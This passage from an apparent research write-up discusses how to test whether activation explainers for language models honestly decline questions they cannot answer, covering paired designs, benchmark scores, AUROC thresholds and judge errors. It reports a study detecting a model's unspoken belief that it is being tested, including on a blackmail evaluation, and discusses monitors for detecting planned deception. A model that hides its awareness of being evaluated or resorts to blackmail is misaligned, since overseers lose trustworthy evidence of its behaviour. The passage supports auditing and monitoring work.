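Suppose 20 of the 80 forced answers are right. That is 25%, compared with 75% for the answers the explainer gave without being forced on the answerable half, so it declined the questions it was worse at. If 60 were right, accuracy would be 75% for both groups, and the explainer's refusals would be unrelated to its ability.

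Forcing the explainer to answer the questions in the unanswerable half checks whether they really are unanswerable. With 20 equally likely words, it should get about 7 or 8 of the 150 right by luck. If it gets 40 right, the answer is reaching it somehow, and those questions don't belong in that half.

Zong and colleagues used a prompt that tells a model to say "I don't know" if it truly doesn't know, and then add its best guess in the same response. This is convenient, but a model may decline more readily when the prompt also asks for a guess. It would be safer to record the refusals first and force the answers in a separate run, for example by starting the reply with "The secret word is".

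Forced and volunteered answers should also have the same format. Torrielli and colleagues found that choosing from a list often recovers a word that free text misses. If the volunteered answers are free text and the forced ones come from a list, the explainer may seem to have withheld answers that it could not have produced in free text.

### What AObench measures

Bauer and colleagues released AObench, a set of eleven evaluations for activation oracles. Three of its scores are especially relevant here, and higher is better for all of them.

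The hallucination score averages four evaluations. In one, a judge checks whether the oracle's account is obviously wrong given the text the activation came from. Another checks whether the oracle gets the subject area right. The other two test whether the oracle can detect missing information and name the numbers in an arithmetic problem. These two mostly measure ability, so an oracle that honestly said it could not read the numbers would presumably be marked down for hallucination.

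The vagueness score measures whether a description is concrete, specific to the problem and possible to refute. Bauer and colleagues' changes to training raised it from 0.076 to 0.205, on a scale where guessing scores zero. "I cannot tell" is not specific to any problem, so it should score badly on this measure too.

The activation-sensitivity score comes closest to the paired design. It takes activations from the same tokens after different earlier text and checks whether the oracle's answers differ meaningfully. Invented answers can differ too, so a high score is a good sign only if the answers are also right. The same material could test refusals if only one of the earlier texts contained the answer.

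As Bauer and colleagues describe them, none of the eleven evaluations treats a refusal as the right answer. Their full set of changes raised the overall score from 0.244 to 0.435, which is good evidence that the oracle improved but doesn't show whether it got better at recognising what it can't read.

On AObench's sycophancy task, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUROC of 0.83, because it favoured "No" whatever the example. The AUROC here ranks examples by their margin, which is the oracle's score for "Yes" minus its score for "No". It does not rank answers by their chance of being right. If sycophantic examples have margins around −1 and the others around −3, the oracle answers "No" every time and gets half of them right, but a cut-off at −2 instead of 0 would get nearly all of them right.

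Researchers can measure refusals in the same way, even on current oracles that almost never decline. They would compute the probability the oracle assigns to "I cannot tell" on each half of every pair. If that probability is reliably higher on the unanswerable half, the oracle has the information and only the cut-off has to change. An AUROC near 0.5 would mean that no cut-off on this score can help.

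A high AUROC can still be misleading if researchers compute it separately for each conversation. Denamganaï, who did this for NLAs, notes that it allows a different threshold for each conversation. For example, the margins might run from 3 to 5 on one target and from −5 to −3 on another. The ranking could be perfect within each target even though no single threshold works for both. A monitor in use has one threshold, so researchers should compute its AUROC over all the cases together.

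### Abstention tests for other models

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. These include questions that have no known answer, rest on false premises or leave out a necessary fact. For three of the datasets, the researchers paired maths and science problems with copies that had everything before the final question deleted, so the unanswerable copies are much shorter. The equivalent for an explainer would be to supply fewer activations in the unanswerable cases, but the number of activations would then reveal which cases were unanswerable.

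The models tested, such as GPT-4o and o1, are now old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. Larger models were hardly better at declining than smaller ones. After extra training in reasoning, models declined 24% fewer unanswerable questions on average. This happened even in maths, where the training made their answers more accurate, so accuracy is a poor substitute for a separate test of refusals.

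Kirichenko and colleagues focused on recall because most of the models rarely declined a question they should have answered. Focusing on recall would be risky for an explainer trained to decline, since such training can easily make it decline too often. They also count a reply as an abstention if it answers only part of the question. For an explainer, it would be better to score each part separately. For example, "A woman of about 45, name not readable" contains two answers and one refusal, and all three could be right.

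Pramono and colleagues sorted failures to decline by type of error, using about 100 replies from each of six models. In 87% to 99% of these replies, the model invented something that was not in the video, rather than drawing a bad conclusion from what was there. An explainer that describes hens when the target's activations represent ice cubes makes a similar mistake. A test should therefore check the evidence an explainer cites as well as its conclusion.

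The prompt made a large difference. When it didn't mention declining, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got 63% of the answerable questions right and declined 49% of the unanswerable ones. When the prompt told models to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, a version of Gemini 3.1 Pro got 71% right and declined 86%, with only 5% needless refusals. Results with one prompt may be a poor guide to results with another, so researchers should test an explainer with the prompt that auditors will use.

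Paired tests also exist for AI agents. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) describes one with 263 paired tasks in which an agent should either act or hold back.

### When nobody knows the right answer

Auditors most want to know about the target's beliefs and plans, but there are usually no known answers to check the explainer's reports against. Researchers can still change the target's situation in a way that should make a belief more or less likely, and check whether the reports change accordingly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for Claude Opus 4.6's belief that it was being tested.

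They ran the NLA on 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript. A language model graded each explanation, and a transcript counted as "aware" if at least one of the 50 mentioned a test. They then made three comparisons.

1. **Tests and real use.** The measure exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing. Among 50 transcripts of real coding work, the grader flagged two, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.
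2. **Steering.** The researchers computed a vector from the difference between a prompt that said the model was undergoing testing and a matched prompt that did not. Adding the vector raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure.
3. **Realism.** Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more like real requests. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the differences were within the noise.

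The agreement between the three results is decent evidence that the explanations track something related to testing, but each result has weaknesses. For example, the steering result may show only that the NLA can read a vector about testing that someone has just added.

None of the comparisons shows how strongly the model believed anything. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a measure of 20% does not mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. The measure depends heavily on the 50-token rule. If each explanation has a 0.1% chance of a false mention, independently of the others, 5% of transcripts count as aware with 50 tokens and 18% with 200. The rule can also miss real cases. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the measure was lower than the rate at which the model wrote openly about being tested, apparently because the 50 tokens usually fell outside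 the relevant passage.

The method can therefore show that an explainer's reports change in the right direction, but not whether declining was right in a particular case. It could still expose a bad explainer. If an explainer declined equally often however strongly researchers steered the model, its refusals would probably have little to do with the model's state.

The section-sign model provides a better reference for checking an explainer's answers than the source of a prompt does. With its usual system prompt, the model produced the sign on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a standard exam-style benchmark, 15% of prompts from real users, and only 5% of prompts from HarmBench, a safety test. If an explainer said "no sign of a test" about a HarmBench prompt, a researcher who labelled prompts by their source would usually mark a correct reading as wrong. But the sign is only a proxy for the model's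 belief, because it appears in response to the cues of exam-style questions and is mostly absent when the model is suspicious of a user's intentions.

### Identifying a state and choosing between hypotheses

Denamganaï distinguishes two abilities that are easy to confuse in testing. Identification means matching a description to its activation. Discrimination means telling a true description of an activation from a false one. The NLA in that study was perfect at identification but barely better than chance at discrimination when the false description changed a single claim.

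The reconstructor's errors help explain this. Replacing a description with one from another conversation raised the angle between the rebuilt and the original activation by 23.86 degrees. Changing one claim, such as "trademark" to "copyright", raised it by only 0.06 degrees on average. A light paraphrase that kept every claim raised it by 1.78 degrees, so rewording a true description increased the error far more than making one of its claims false. The altered descriptions also identified their own activation among 40 about 95% of the time, the same rate as the originals.

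Swapping in an unrelated text's activation is therefore a weak test on its own. The pairs need halves that differ in a single fact.

A yes/no query is a discrimination task. Answering "Is the user asking about trademarks?" means choosing between the claim and its negation, exactly one of which is true. Denamganaï points out that comparing their scores needs no threshold, because each serves as the reference for the other. "Trademarks or copyright?" differs because the user may be asking about neither.

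An activation may not contain enough information to decide between a claim and its negation. A simple check is to ask the explainer about both. An explainer that favours "no" may answer "no" to "Is the user asking about trademarks?" and also to "Is the user asking about something other than trademarks?" Contradictory answers like these should count as no information about the activation. Consistent answers are necessary but not sufficient, because an explainer can also produce them by guessing from the question.

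Auditors should also test a suspicion against a specific, innocent explanation. If an explainer answers "yes" to "Is the model planning to deceive the user?", it may have detected only that the conversation is about deception. The test should include conversations about deception in which the model is honest.

In Denamganaï's experiment, the changed claims were all about the conversation itself. A monitor that reads only the conversation could in principle get them right, although Denamganaï did not test this. An explainer can be more useful than such a monitor only on claims that the conversation does not settle. The test therefore needs claims of this kind, with answers that the researchers know because they created the state being explained.

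### Errors by the judge

Most of these tests use a language model to decide whether a reply is a refusal and whether an answer is right. The judge for AbstentionBench, Llama 3.1 8B, agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample. If a judge labels both refusals and answers correctly with probability $a$, and the true refusal rate is $r$, the measured rate is

$$a\,r + (1-a)(1-r)$$

With $a = 0.88$, the worked example's refusal rates of 75% and 40% would appear as 69% and 42%. The gap between the halves, which the test is meant to measure, would shrink from 35 points to 27. An explainer that never declined would appear to decline 12% of the time. Researchers can correct for this if they have checked the judge by hand on enough replies of both kinds.

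Other studies used better judges. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 explanations. Pramono and colleagues took a majority vote among three models, which all agreed on 88% to 99.5% of cases, depending on the task. Agreement among models is weaker evidence than agreement with people, since language models often make the same mistakes.

A judge that is accurate on clear cases may still do badly on close ones. On the easiest cases, Denamganaï's judge labelled identical descriptions the same 97.5% of the time and heavily altered ones different 100% of the time. It also labelled only 48% of the descriptions meant to contain one false claim as changed in meaning. Some edits only swapped near-synonyms, such as "benefits" for "advantages". Without that check, about half of the supposedly false descriptions might have been true.

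The wording of the question can affect scores as much as the choice of judge. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording shifted their oracles' scores by up to 10% in either direction. A difference of a few points between two explainers therefore means little unless it holds across several wordings.

Tests with exact answers avoid most of these problems, but simple scoring software can still mistake a refusal for an answer. Torrielli and colleagues counted whichever of the 20 candidate words appeared first in a reply as the answer. That worked for oracles that never decline, but "I cannot tell whether it is moon or ship" would count as "moon". The explainer should use a fixed phrase to decline, and the software should check for that phrase before it looks for an answer.
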